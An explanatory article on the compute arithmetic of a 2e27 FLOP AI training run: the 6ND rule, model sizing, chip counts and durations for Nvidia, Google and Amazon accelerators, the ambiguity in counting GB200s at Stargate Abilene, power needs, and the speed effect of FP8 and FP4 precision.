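# How many accelerator chips a 2e27 FLOP training run needs, and how long it takes

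## What is a training run of 2e27 FLOP?

A training run is the computation that turns a neural network full of random numbers into a working AI model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a decimal point. The notation 2e27 means a 2 followed by 27 zeros. That is about 100 times as many operations as outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train the original GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023.

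FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed, though many writers use "FLOPS" for both. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 1e15 FLOP/s. This is 8.6e19 FLOP, so a run of 2e27 FLOP is about 23 million petaFLOP/s-days. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, rounds the unit to 1e20 FLOP.

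Accelerator chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, do this work. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s and its later Blackwell chips about 2.5e15. Shorter number formats raise the speed without changing the number of operations. A Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon, and some writers count each piece as a chip, which doubles the total. It is safer to count packages, so that a Blackwell package is one chip and Nvidia's GB200 module, which holds two packages, is two.

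A single H100 chip would need about 170,000 years to finish a run of this size. This assumes it does about 1e21 FLOP in a month at 40% of its peak speed, a rule of thumb from an early-2025 forum exchange in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. Developers therefore join tens of thousands of chips into a cluster with fast links and split the training of a single model across all of them.

GPT-4 illustrates how a cluster's speed determines the length of a training run. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong essay, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, based on rumours ranging from 20,000 to 25,000. Each A100 peaks at 0.3e15 FLOP/s, so the cluster peaks at 7.2e18 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, it would take roughly 80 days to perform 2e25 FLOP.

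A training run starts with pretraining, historically the largest stage, in which engineers adjust the network step by step to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024, when new methods for "reasoning models" made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, but did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. A figure of 2e27 FLOP could therefore mean pretraining alone, or a smaller pretraining run followed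 by a lot of reinforcement learning.

### What 2e27 is measured against

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so comparisons with it rely on estimates. In a list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, based on the likely hardware and training duration, and labels the figure "low-precision". Dividing 2e27 by this figure gives 95, but the estimate is only precise enough to support "about 100 times". The largest entry in the list, which dates from 2025, is xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP.

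Commentators on AI often assume that each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more raw compute, and each half number for about 10 times. On that scale, GPT-4 at 2e25 FLOP leads to a "GPT-5" at 2e27 and a "GPT-6" at 2e29. No laboratory has defined its models by this rule, although people at OpenAI have come close. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes a video in which OpenAI staff discuss training that model, and one speaker says they "kind of used" the convention of a 100-fold step per major number. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports that OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, asked why GPT-4.5 was not called GPT-5, placed it at the "next order of magnitude".

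Outsiders cannot confirm even that half step. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, put GPT-4.5 at 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reaches the same factor from five times the parameters and twice the data, but warns of big error bars. Epoch's list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4, while Nesov suggests about 3e26, or fifteen times. GPT-5 then broke the naming convention. Epoch AI concludes that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. A product name is therefore poor evidence of a model's compute, and "100 times GPT-4" is best read only as an amount of compute.

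### From FLOP to a model's size

The number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens it is trained on determine how many FLOP pretraining takes. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Tokens are the small units into which software splits the training text. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and a common conversion is 0.75 words per token.

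Take one parameter and one token. In the forward pass, where the network computes its prediction, the parameter multiplies one number and the product goes into a running sum. That makes 2 operations. The backward pass then works out how the error in the prediction would change if each number in the network changed. Every matrix of weights takes part in two multiplications here, one to find the correction for the weights themselves and one to carry the error back to the layer before. Each costs as much as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4 operations. The total is 6 per parameter per token, and for N parameters and D tokens the compute C is:

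C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), the technical paper for an open code-writing model, derives it the same way, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach it in a University of Washington course. The count treats a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Chip makers usually do the same when they state peak speeds, as Epoch AI points out, so one can divide the number of operations by the stated speed without a conversion.

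The rule is approximate because it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the others in the same passage. This computation grows with the length of the passage. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of the omitted computation to the rule's total as the passage length divided by eight times the network's width. For a width of about 8,000, passages of 8,000 tokens add an eighth to the total, and attention exceeds everything else only beyond 64,000 tokens. *CWM* counts half as much computation for attention, because a language model compares each token only with those before it. For ordinary pretraining, the error is perhaps 5 to 15%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

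The meaning of N is a bigger source of error. A dense model uses every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) defines the active parameters as those a token passes through: the attention weights, any dense layers and the chosen experts, but not the embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers. The idle experts take up memory but require almost no arithmetic. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the compute of such a model as six times the active parameters times the tokens.

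Interconnects repeats the common belief that GPT-4 had over 1 trillion parameters in total, with about 200 billion active. Using the active figure, 2e25 FLOP implies about 17 trillion training tokens. Mistakenly using the total would give at most 3.3 trillion.

### A worked example

In this formula, 2e27 FLOP fixes only the product of N and D, so a developer can use it to train a huge model on little text or a smaller model on a lot of text. Choosing between them requires a ratio of tokens to active parameters, r. Substituting D = rN gives C = 6rN², so N = √(C/(6r)).

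Nesov assumes 120 training tokens per active parameter for a model with 8x sparsity, meaning that about one parameter in eight is active. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training compute is 720 times the square of the number of active parameters. A 2e27 FLOP run would therefore train a model with about 1.7 trillion active parameters, and some 13 trillion in total, on 200 trillion tokens.

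The figure of 120 tokens per parameter is the product of two measurements. The developers of Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta, found that about 40 tokens per parameter minimizes prediction error for a fixed compute budget of 4e25 FLOP. Nesov multiplies this by three for 8x sparsity and by six for roughly 30x sparsity, reading these factors off the charts of a January 2025 paper, evidently that of Abnar and colleagues. The direction of the adjustment is well supported, since Abnar and colleagues found that as the share of idle experts rises, the best total size goes up and the best active size goes down, which leaves compute for more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same pattern at five compute budgets. The size of the adjustment is much less certain, because Abnar and colleagues illustrate their results at 1e20 FLOP, which is 20 million times less than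 2e27.

Another published formula gives a noticeably different answer. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets its token budgets using a scaling law from Tian and colleagues, in which the optimal number of tokens is 5.2232 times C to the power 0.4905. Extrapolated to 2e27 FLOP, far more compute than they can have tested, the law gives about 130 trillion tokens and 2.6 trillion active parameters, or 50 tokens per active parameter. Under this law, the ratio falls slowly as compute grows, whereas Nesov reasons that it rises, from 20 in DeepMind's Chinchilla study at 6e23 FLOP to 40 for Llama 3.

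| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dense model, Chinchilla | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 40 | Dense model, Llama 3 405B | 2.9 trillion | 115 trillion |
| 50 | Mixture-of-experts law of Tian and colleagues | 2.6 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 120 | Nesov, 8x sparsity | 1.7 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 240 | Nesov, about 30x sparsity | 1.2 trillion | 283 trillion |

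Model size and token count depend on the square root of the ratio, so the disagreement over the ratio has a smaller effect on them. A sixfold increase in the ratio, from 40 to 240, changes each by a factor of only 2.4. The total arithmetic is 2e27 FLOP in every row, whatever the ratio.

The ratio of tokens to parameters affects how much data the run needs. Nesov's case uses 200 trillion tokens, which happens to equal his 2026 guess at how much unique pretraining data exists, perhaps half of it text. On his assumptions, 2e27 FLOP is therefore about the largest run that can use every token just once. At a ratio of 240, the developer would have to go through all the data 1.4 times, and at 40, a little over half of it would be enough.

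The size of that stock is uncertain. The datasets developers have disclosed are much smaller. Nesov cites 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Five passes over the larger one would also make 200 trillion, and he cites a 2023 paper in which about five repetitions did nearly as well as fresh text. A commenter on his essay objected that the paper's experiments used less than 1 trillion tokens, so the result may not hold for datasets forty times larger. The objection seems fair, and nobody in the discussion had data to answer it.

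Developers also deliberately train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's table of open models includes two dense models from June 2024 that were trained on 26 tokens per parameter (Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B) and 96 (Alibaba's Qwen2-72B). Study notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* episode raise the possibility of models trained at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. At 2e27 FLOP, such a model would have 0.4 trillion active parameters and train on over 800 trillion tokens. That is four times Nesov's stock, so most of the training data would have to be repeated or synthetic.

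### What the figure leaves out

Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute for a model's final training run, which is what the 2e27 FLOP figure measures. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to other work. Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported in the press. It roughly estimates that GPT-4.5's final run cost between $200 million and $500 million, at most a tenth of the 2024 total.

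Experiments take much of the rest. In the video that Lockwood transcribes, OpenAI staff mention "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5, which were meant to find problems early. Estimates can also leave out failed stretches of the main run. Chen told The Decoder that OpenAI often stops a run, analyses what is happening and restarts it. The 6ND rule counts each training token once, however many times the cluster had to process it, while an estimate from chips and calendar days includes the repeated work unless someone subtracts it.

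If a large model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute that trained the larger. Epoch AI asks whether it should, and there is no agreed answer. Generating the data takes fairly little compute, because each token needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 operations per active parameter. A model with 1.7 trillion active parameters could write a trillion tokens using about 3e24 FLOP, less than 0.2% of a 2e27 FLOP run.

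Serving users takes little compute per token for the same reason, but there are many tokens. Serving takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, against 6 in training, so the model in the worked example will have used as much compute on serving as on pretraining once it has processed 600 trillion tokens for users. Company accounts combine all of these uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the size of any single training run can't be determined from that total.

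## How many chips does it take, and for how long?

The length of a training run is its total work divided by the useful speed of the cluster:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × goodput)

Peak speed is the chip maker's stated maximum for ordinary matrices in the number format the developer uses, here the 16-bit format BF16. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the operations that the 6ND rule counts, and 40% is a common assumption for large clusters. Goodput is the share of calendar time in which the cluster makes lasting progress, excluding time lost to failures and restarts. First estimates usually set goodput to 1, which is somewhat optimistic. At a goodput of 0.9, a 3.8-month run would take 4.2 months.

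Researchers also use the formula in reverse. When a developer publishes its hardware but not its compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed in the relevant number format and an assumed utilisation.

At 40% of 1e15 FLOP/s, an H100 does 4e14 useful operations per second. A month of 30.4 days has 2.63 million seconds, so the chip does about 1.05e21 FLOP a month. Romeo Dean (romeo on LessWrong), one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the rounded figure of 1e21 as a rule of thumb in the forum exchange. With this figure, the size of a run in units of 1e21 FLOP is also its size in H100-months.

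Without the rounding, 2e27 FLOP takes 1.9 million H100-months, or 58 million chip-days. A B200-class Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, so the same run takes 0.76 million B200-months, or 23 million chip-days. Any combination of chips and time that multiplies to these totals works, unless the cluster is so large that extra chips stop helping. The A100 cluster that Nesov assumes for GPT-4 would need 22 years for the same run. The H100 total is 1.4 billion chip-hours, which would cost about $3.5 billion at the average rental price of $2.50 an hour that Dean assumed in another comment.

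### Durations for different chips and clusters

At 40% utilisation in BF16, the run lasts this many months:

| Chip | Peak dense BF16, 1e15 FLOP/s | 100,000 chips | 200,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia B200-class | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
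| Google TPU v5p | 0.459 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 0.918 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2.307 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.667 | 28.5 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.671 | 28.4 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

A developer who has a deadline needs the answer the other way round. Dividing the chip-months by the months available gives the size of the cluster:

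| Chip | Million chip-months | Chips for 3 months | For 4 months | For 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.90 | 635,000 | 476,000 | 317,000 |
| Nvidia B200-class | 0.76 | 254,000 | 190,000 | 127,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 0.48 | 159,000 | 119,000 | 79,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 4.15 | 1,382,000 | 1,037,000 | 691,000 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2.07 | 691,000 | 518,000 | 346,000 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 0.83 | 275,000 | 206,000 | 138,000 |
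| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.85 | 951,000 | 713,000 | 476,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.84 | 946,000 | 709,000 | 473,000 |

A four-month run takes from about 120,000 of the fastest chips to over a million of the slowest. Both tables simplify by assuming 40% utilization for every chip, though the links between chips and the software differ from maker to maker. The last digits come from the arithmetic and don't reflect real precision.

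The number of chips is also a poor guide to how much hardware or electricity a run needs, because chips come in very different sizes. The Trainium2 is a roughly 500-watt chip, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, while Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. A four-month run would need 713,000 Trainium2s, drawing about 360 MW, or 476,000 H100s, drawing about 330 MW, counting only the chips themselves.

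### Where the speeds come from

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16, but notes in its datasheet that this is the speed "with sparsity" and that the chip is half as fast without it. The sparse rating applies when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them. Ordinary pretraining uses dense matrices, so the relevant speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89e14 FLOP/s. Rounding this to 1e15 adds an error of about 1%.

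Some H100 products are slower. The same datasheet lists a PCIe card, the standard plug-in format for servers, with a sparse rating of 1,513 teraFLOP/s. Its dense rating is half that, so 100,000 cards would need about 25 months instead of 19. Large training clusters generally use the faster SXM version, which is the baseline here.

Nvidia rates the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell chips with the company's fastest links, at 360 petaFLOP/s in BF16, which is again the sparse speed. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists the dense speed as 180 petaFLOP/s, or 2.5 per chip. The B200 chips in Nvidia's eight-chip HGX servers are slightly slower. Nvidia specifies a sparse speed of 36 petaFLOP/s per server, or 2.25 dense per chip, so 200,000 of these chips would take 4.2 months instead of 3.8. The later Blackwell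 Ultra chips have the same BF16 speeds and mainly improve memory and speed in shorter number formats.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a dense BF16 peak of 4 petaFLOP/s, according to Nvidia. That is 1.6 times the speed of a GB200 chip, less than the doubling Dean had tentatively assumed before Nvidia published the figure. Nvidia also claims that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model of 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many chips as GB200. Based on BF16 speed alone, Rubin would still need 63% as many chips. The rest of the saving presumably comes from shorter number formats and faster links.

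Amazon's chips show an even bigger gap between formats. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists 667 teraFLOP/s in BF16 for Trainium2 and 671 for Trainium3, a gain of less than 1%, although the newer chip is almost twice as fast in FP8. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists totals of 42,944 teraFLOP/s for 64 chips and 96,624 for 144, both of which work out to 671 per chip. A developer training entirely in BF16 would therefore finish hardly any sooner with Trainium3s than with the same number of Trainium2s, apart from any gain in utilisation from the newer chips' better memory and links.

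The speeds for Google's chips come from a table in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, which also lists Ironwood at 4,614 teraFLOP/s in FP8. Google quoted that higher figure when it announced the chip, and at least one forum poster mistook it for the BF16 speed in an estimate, which would halve the calculated duration of the run.

The tables leave out the TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, because its only published peak is in a 4-bit format. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give that peak as 12.6 petaFLOP/s in FP4. They write that a single network can link over 134,000 of these chips and deliver more than 1,700 exaFLOP/s, which is 134,000 times the FP4 peak. With that total, the formula gives 34 days for 2e27 FLOP. Speed usually halves each time the number of bits doubles, so my guess is that BF16 runs at a quarter of the FP4 speed. The same cluster would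 then need about four and a half months.

### What counts as a GB200?

In March 2025, Bloomberg reported on the chips planned for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure venture. The version reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI, Oracle Eye Nvidia Chips for Stargate* (2025), cites one unnamed person, who expected 16,000 "GB200 semiconductors" by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. The headline of Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* uses the term "GPUs", but the article's text uses only "GB200s".

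Nesov argued on LessWrong that 64,000 GB200s at Abilene were far too few for a training system, since xAI's Colossus cluster, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, already had more compute. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed.) His comparison holds if a GB200 is one chip, because Abilene would then have had the equivalent of 160,000 H100s. If a GB200 is two chips, Abilene would have had the equivalent of 320,000, well above what Colossus had at the time.

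Dean replied that each GB200 counts as two chips, so 16,000 of them are 32,000 chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. He agreed that this was still very low and suspected that the report was misleading or covered only some of the chips. He estimated that 100,000 GB200s could do 2e27 FLOP in four months. Each GB200 is as fast as five H100s, so the cluster is equivalent to 500,000 H100s and does 5e26 FLOP a month.

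Nesov preferred to count individual chips. He pointed out that a GB200 system with 200,000 chips is equivalent to 500,000 H100s, not a million. He considered 200,000 chips enough to train a 2e27 FLOP model.

The two estimates describe the same cluster. Dean counts 100,000 modules, which contain the 200,000 chips that Nesov counts. Dean's figure of four months differs from the table above only by a 5% rounding of an H100's monthly output. Without that rounding, the time is 3.8 months.

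Dean defined the product correctly. Nvidia describes the "GB200 Grace Blackwell Superchip" as two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU. Nesov was worried about looser phrases such as "100K GB200 cluster", where GB200 may only describe the type of chip. Dean came to agree, writing that he had been confident such a phrase meant 200,000 chips until he remembered an article that used B200 and GB200 interchangeably.

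For the 64,000 GB200s in the Bloomberg story, the possible readings give very different training times:

| One "GB200" is | Blackwell chips | Equivalent H100s in BF16 | Time for 2e27 FLOP | Power at 2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 64,000 | 160,000 | 12 months | 130 MW |
| A superchip with two chips | 128,000 | 320,000 | 6 months | 260 MW |
| A rack with 72 chips | 4.6 million | 11.5 million | 5 days | 9,200 MW |

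Nobody in the exchange proposed the last reading, and the power alone rules it out. The other two are plausible from the wording. The initial 16,000 would have needed two years at two chips each, or four years at one, so either way they were too few for a run of this size by themselves.

### Power as a check on the count

Nesov tried to determine the number of chips at Abilene from the electricity supply. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws 120 to 130 kW, or about 1.7 kW per chip, and he used 2 kW per chip to include the rest of the data centre. At that rate, the 200,000 chips discussed in the exchange need about 400 MW. Running them for 3.8 months would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours.

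Power per chip rises with each generation, but more slowly than speed. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kW each. The 119,000 Rubin chips that would finish the run in four months therefore need about 300 MW, compared with 380 MW for enough Blackwell chips to finish in the same time.

The power figures for Abilene leave the number of chips uncertain. In an early statement, Crusoe, the company building the site, mentioned 200 MW and 100,000 GPUs per building. Nesov took the 200 MW to describe one building, which fits 100,000 chips at 2 kW each, and guessed that two such buildings were mostly complete. But Crusoe (2025) later announced that the first two buildings had "200+ megawatts" between them and that each could operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack, and 50,000 racks would need about 7,200 MW, so Crusoe must have meant something smaller.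 If it meant superchips, each building would hold 100,000 chips, as in the earlier statement, but the pair would need 400 MW. If it meant single chips, the pair would need 200 MW, which matches the announced power but contradicts the earlier count.

The plan for the whole campus falls in between. Crusoe gives 1.2 GW for eight buildings, an average of 150 MW each, enough for 75,000 chips per building. Nesov's figure of 100,000 per building looks somewhat high on this evidence, though a difference of a few hundred watts per chip would change the result considerably.

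Later reports about the same site had the same ambiguity. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, wrote that Oracle would lease a data centre with 400,000 "GB200 chips" and, in the next sentence, that it would buy 400,000 "super-chips" for about $40 billion. That is $100,000 each, the total cost Dean had assumed for a two-chip module, which suggests 800,000 chips. But 800,000 chips would need 1,600 MW, and the site was to have no more than 1,200 MW. The run would take 1.9 months with 400,000 chips and about one month with 800,000.

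Rack counts are less confusing, provided the type of rack is clear. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* describes the first deliveries to Abilene as "GB200 racks". Each holds 72 chips, so a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 2,800 racks.

### Other ways to miscount

Counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a package, can also double the chip total. The Tom's Hardware table lists 144 compute chiplets in 72 packages for a GB200 NVL72 rack, and 128 chiplets for a 64-chip Trainium3 server. Nvidia originally announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of dies, but now sells it as the NVL72, after the number of packages. Assuming that an NVL144 has 144 chips at 4 petaFLOP/s each gives half the correct training time.

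Confusing sparse and dense speeds has the same effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16 for the B200 and 5 for the Blackwell Ultra B300. The first figure is dense and the second is sparse, which makes the speed appear to double between generations. Halving every rating Nvidia publishes would also be wrong, because some are already dense. On the same page, Nvidia marks Rubin's BF16 speed as dense and its FP4 inference speed as sparse.

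Other makers use different ratios of sparse to dense speed. The Trainium3 article by Tom's Hardware lists a Trainium2 server at 164 petaFLOP/s in sparse BF16 and 83.2 in dense FP8. The FP8 figure matches 64 chips at AWS's rating, although the table lists only 48 packages. Sixty-four chips have a dense BF16 speed of 43 petaFLOP/s, so the sparse rating is nearly four times the dense one. Halving the sparse rating would still give almost twice the dense speed.

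Researchers use H100-equivalents to add up fleets of different chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, Dean's supplement to the scenario, uses them as its main unit. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s in both BF16 and FP8, but for some newer chips the conversion depends on the format. Epoch AI compares dense 8-bit speeds, or 16-bit speeds for chips without 8-bit support. By this definition, a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100s, though in BF16 it is only as fast as 4. A Trainium3 counts as 1.3 H100s, but in BF16 it is two thirds as fast as one.

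This makes a big difference to the estimated time. A million H100s training in BF16 would finish 2e27 FLOP in 1.9 months. A million of Epoch's H100-equivalents would take 4.2 months if they were Rubin chips (113,000 of them) and 3.6 months if they were Trainium3s (about 790,000). The discrepancy doesn't arise with Ironwood, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in either format.

Older figures may use yet another unit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, measures clusters in 16-bit FLOP/s, which can go straight into the formula. It projects that, if trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and a speed of 2e22 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that system could do the arithmetic for a 2e27 FLOP run in about three days.

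## How much does numerical precision change the answer?

The tables above are for training in BF16. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and its Blackwell chips are twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, so training in FP8 could take as little as half the time. With 200,000 B200-class chips at 40% utilisation, the run takes 116 days (3.8 months) in BF16. FP8 raises the peak to 5e15 FLOP/s per chip, which cuts the run to 58 days if utilisation stays at 40%. Utilisation usually falls in FP8, though, so 66 days is a more realistic estimate.

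### How the formats store a number

All of these formats work like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, the exponent bits store a power of two, and the mantissa bits store the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and more mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Next number above 1 | Nearest value to 3.14159 |
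|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3e38 | 1.0078 | 3.1406 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 | 3.25 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) defined the two versions of FP8. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate numbers that flow between layers), and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients (the corrections that the backward pass computes).

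FP4 has only 15 distinct values, the largest being 6. To fit a network's numbers into this narrow range, the software multiplies each group of them by a shared scale factor before rounding, then reverses the scaling after the matrix multiplication. If one number in a group is unusually large, a scale that fits it can cause the small numbers to round to zero. Smaller groups reduce this error. NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, has an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, which brings the storage to about 4.5 bits per value. The older MXFP4 standard has groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors.

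### Why training speeds up by less than the chip

A chip's matrix units take in a roughly fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the length of each number lets them process twice as many. The multiplier circuits also shrink when numbers have fewer digits. But the speedup depends on the chip's design and isn't always double. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, lists FP8 at twice the BF16 speed on both the GB200 and the later GB300, but FP4 at four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300.

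Only part of a training step gets this speed-up. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a recipe that uses FP8 for the multiplications in the network's linear layers, which make up most of the arithmetic. The embedding tables, the output layer, the routers that choose experts, the normalisation steps and the attention operation stay in BF16 or 32-bit precision. The master copy of the weights and the running sums of gradients also stay in higher precision, because each update changes a weight only slightly and a lower-precision format would round many of the changes away.

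Many of the remaining operations wouldn't run much faster in a shorter format. Micikevicius and colleagues point out that steps such as normalisation and weight updates spend most of their time waiting for memory. Converting between formats also takes time. On Hopper chips, DeepSeek's software had to read BF16 activations from memory, convert them to FP8, write them back and read them again for the multiplication.

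Suppose a BF16 training step spends a fraction f of its time on operations that run twice as fast in FP8, and nothing else changes. The step then takes 1 − f/2 of its original time. Training speeds up by a factor of 1.67 if f is 80%, and by 1.82 if f is 90%.

Measured utilisation falls in FP8 because the peak speed doubles while the useful speed rises by less. If a cluster has 40% utilisation in BF16 and trains 1.67 times as fast in FP8, its utilisation drops to 33%, even though the run finishes sooner.

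Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, a SemiAnalysis article, report that AI laboratories reached up to 40% utilisation in 16-bit formats and up to 35% in FP8 on H100s, in runs with trillion-parameter models. That implies a speed-up of 1.75, or about 86% of the step running twice as fast. If the same share holds for 200,000 Blackwell chips, the run takes this long:

| Format | Peak per chip, 1e15 FLOP/s | Days at 40% utilisation | Days if 86% of the step speeds up | Implied utilisation |
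|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 116 | 116 | 40% |
| FP8 | 5 | 58 | 66 | 35% |
| FP4 on GB200 | 10 | 29 | 41 | 28% |
| FP4 on GB300 | 15 | 19 | 33 | 23% |

The FP4 rows are optimistic, because developers convert fewer layers to FP4 than to FP8. In its main FP4 experiment, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. If those layers do 16% of the linear arithmetic, the GB200 figure rises from 41 days to about 53, a modest improvement on the 66 days for FP8.

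### Evidence for FP8 training

The early evidence for FP8 came from simulation. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded the inputs of each matrix multiplication to values that FP8 can represent but did the arithmetic in 16-bit formats, so their experiments did not test real FP8 hardware. They compared language models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. A model with 22 billion parameters had a perplexity of 7.24 in FP8 and 7.21 in the 16-bit baseline. A model with 175 billion parameters, measured three quarters of the way through training, had a perplexity of 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in the baseline.

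DeepSeek found that Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits when it added up the products in an FP8 multiplication. In a test that summed 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved this by moving the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 products. It also gave each group of 128 activations its own scale factor. When it tried coarser groups for the activation gradients, training diverged on a model with 16 billion parameters.

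DeepSeek compared the full FP8 recipe with BF16 on two mixture-of-experts models. One had about 16 billion total parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. On both, the FP8 loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. DeepSeek considers this difference no larger than the random variation between runs.

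The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so its training took about 1.1e23 FLOP. A run of 2e27 FLOP is 18,000 times larger. DeepSeek then trained V3 in FP8, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A 2e27 FLOP run is still 600 times larger than that. DeepSeek also had no BF16 version of V3 to compare it with.

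Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, write that no open large model had used FP8 training before V3. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a sceptical paper on training stability, takes the fact that DeepSeek had to write custom software for V3 as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods were not economically viable. The paper also calls for rigorous tests of whether new FP8 methods match BF16. DeepSeek's comparison partly answers this, but only for models small enough that a laboratory can afford to train them twice.

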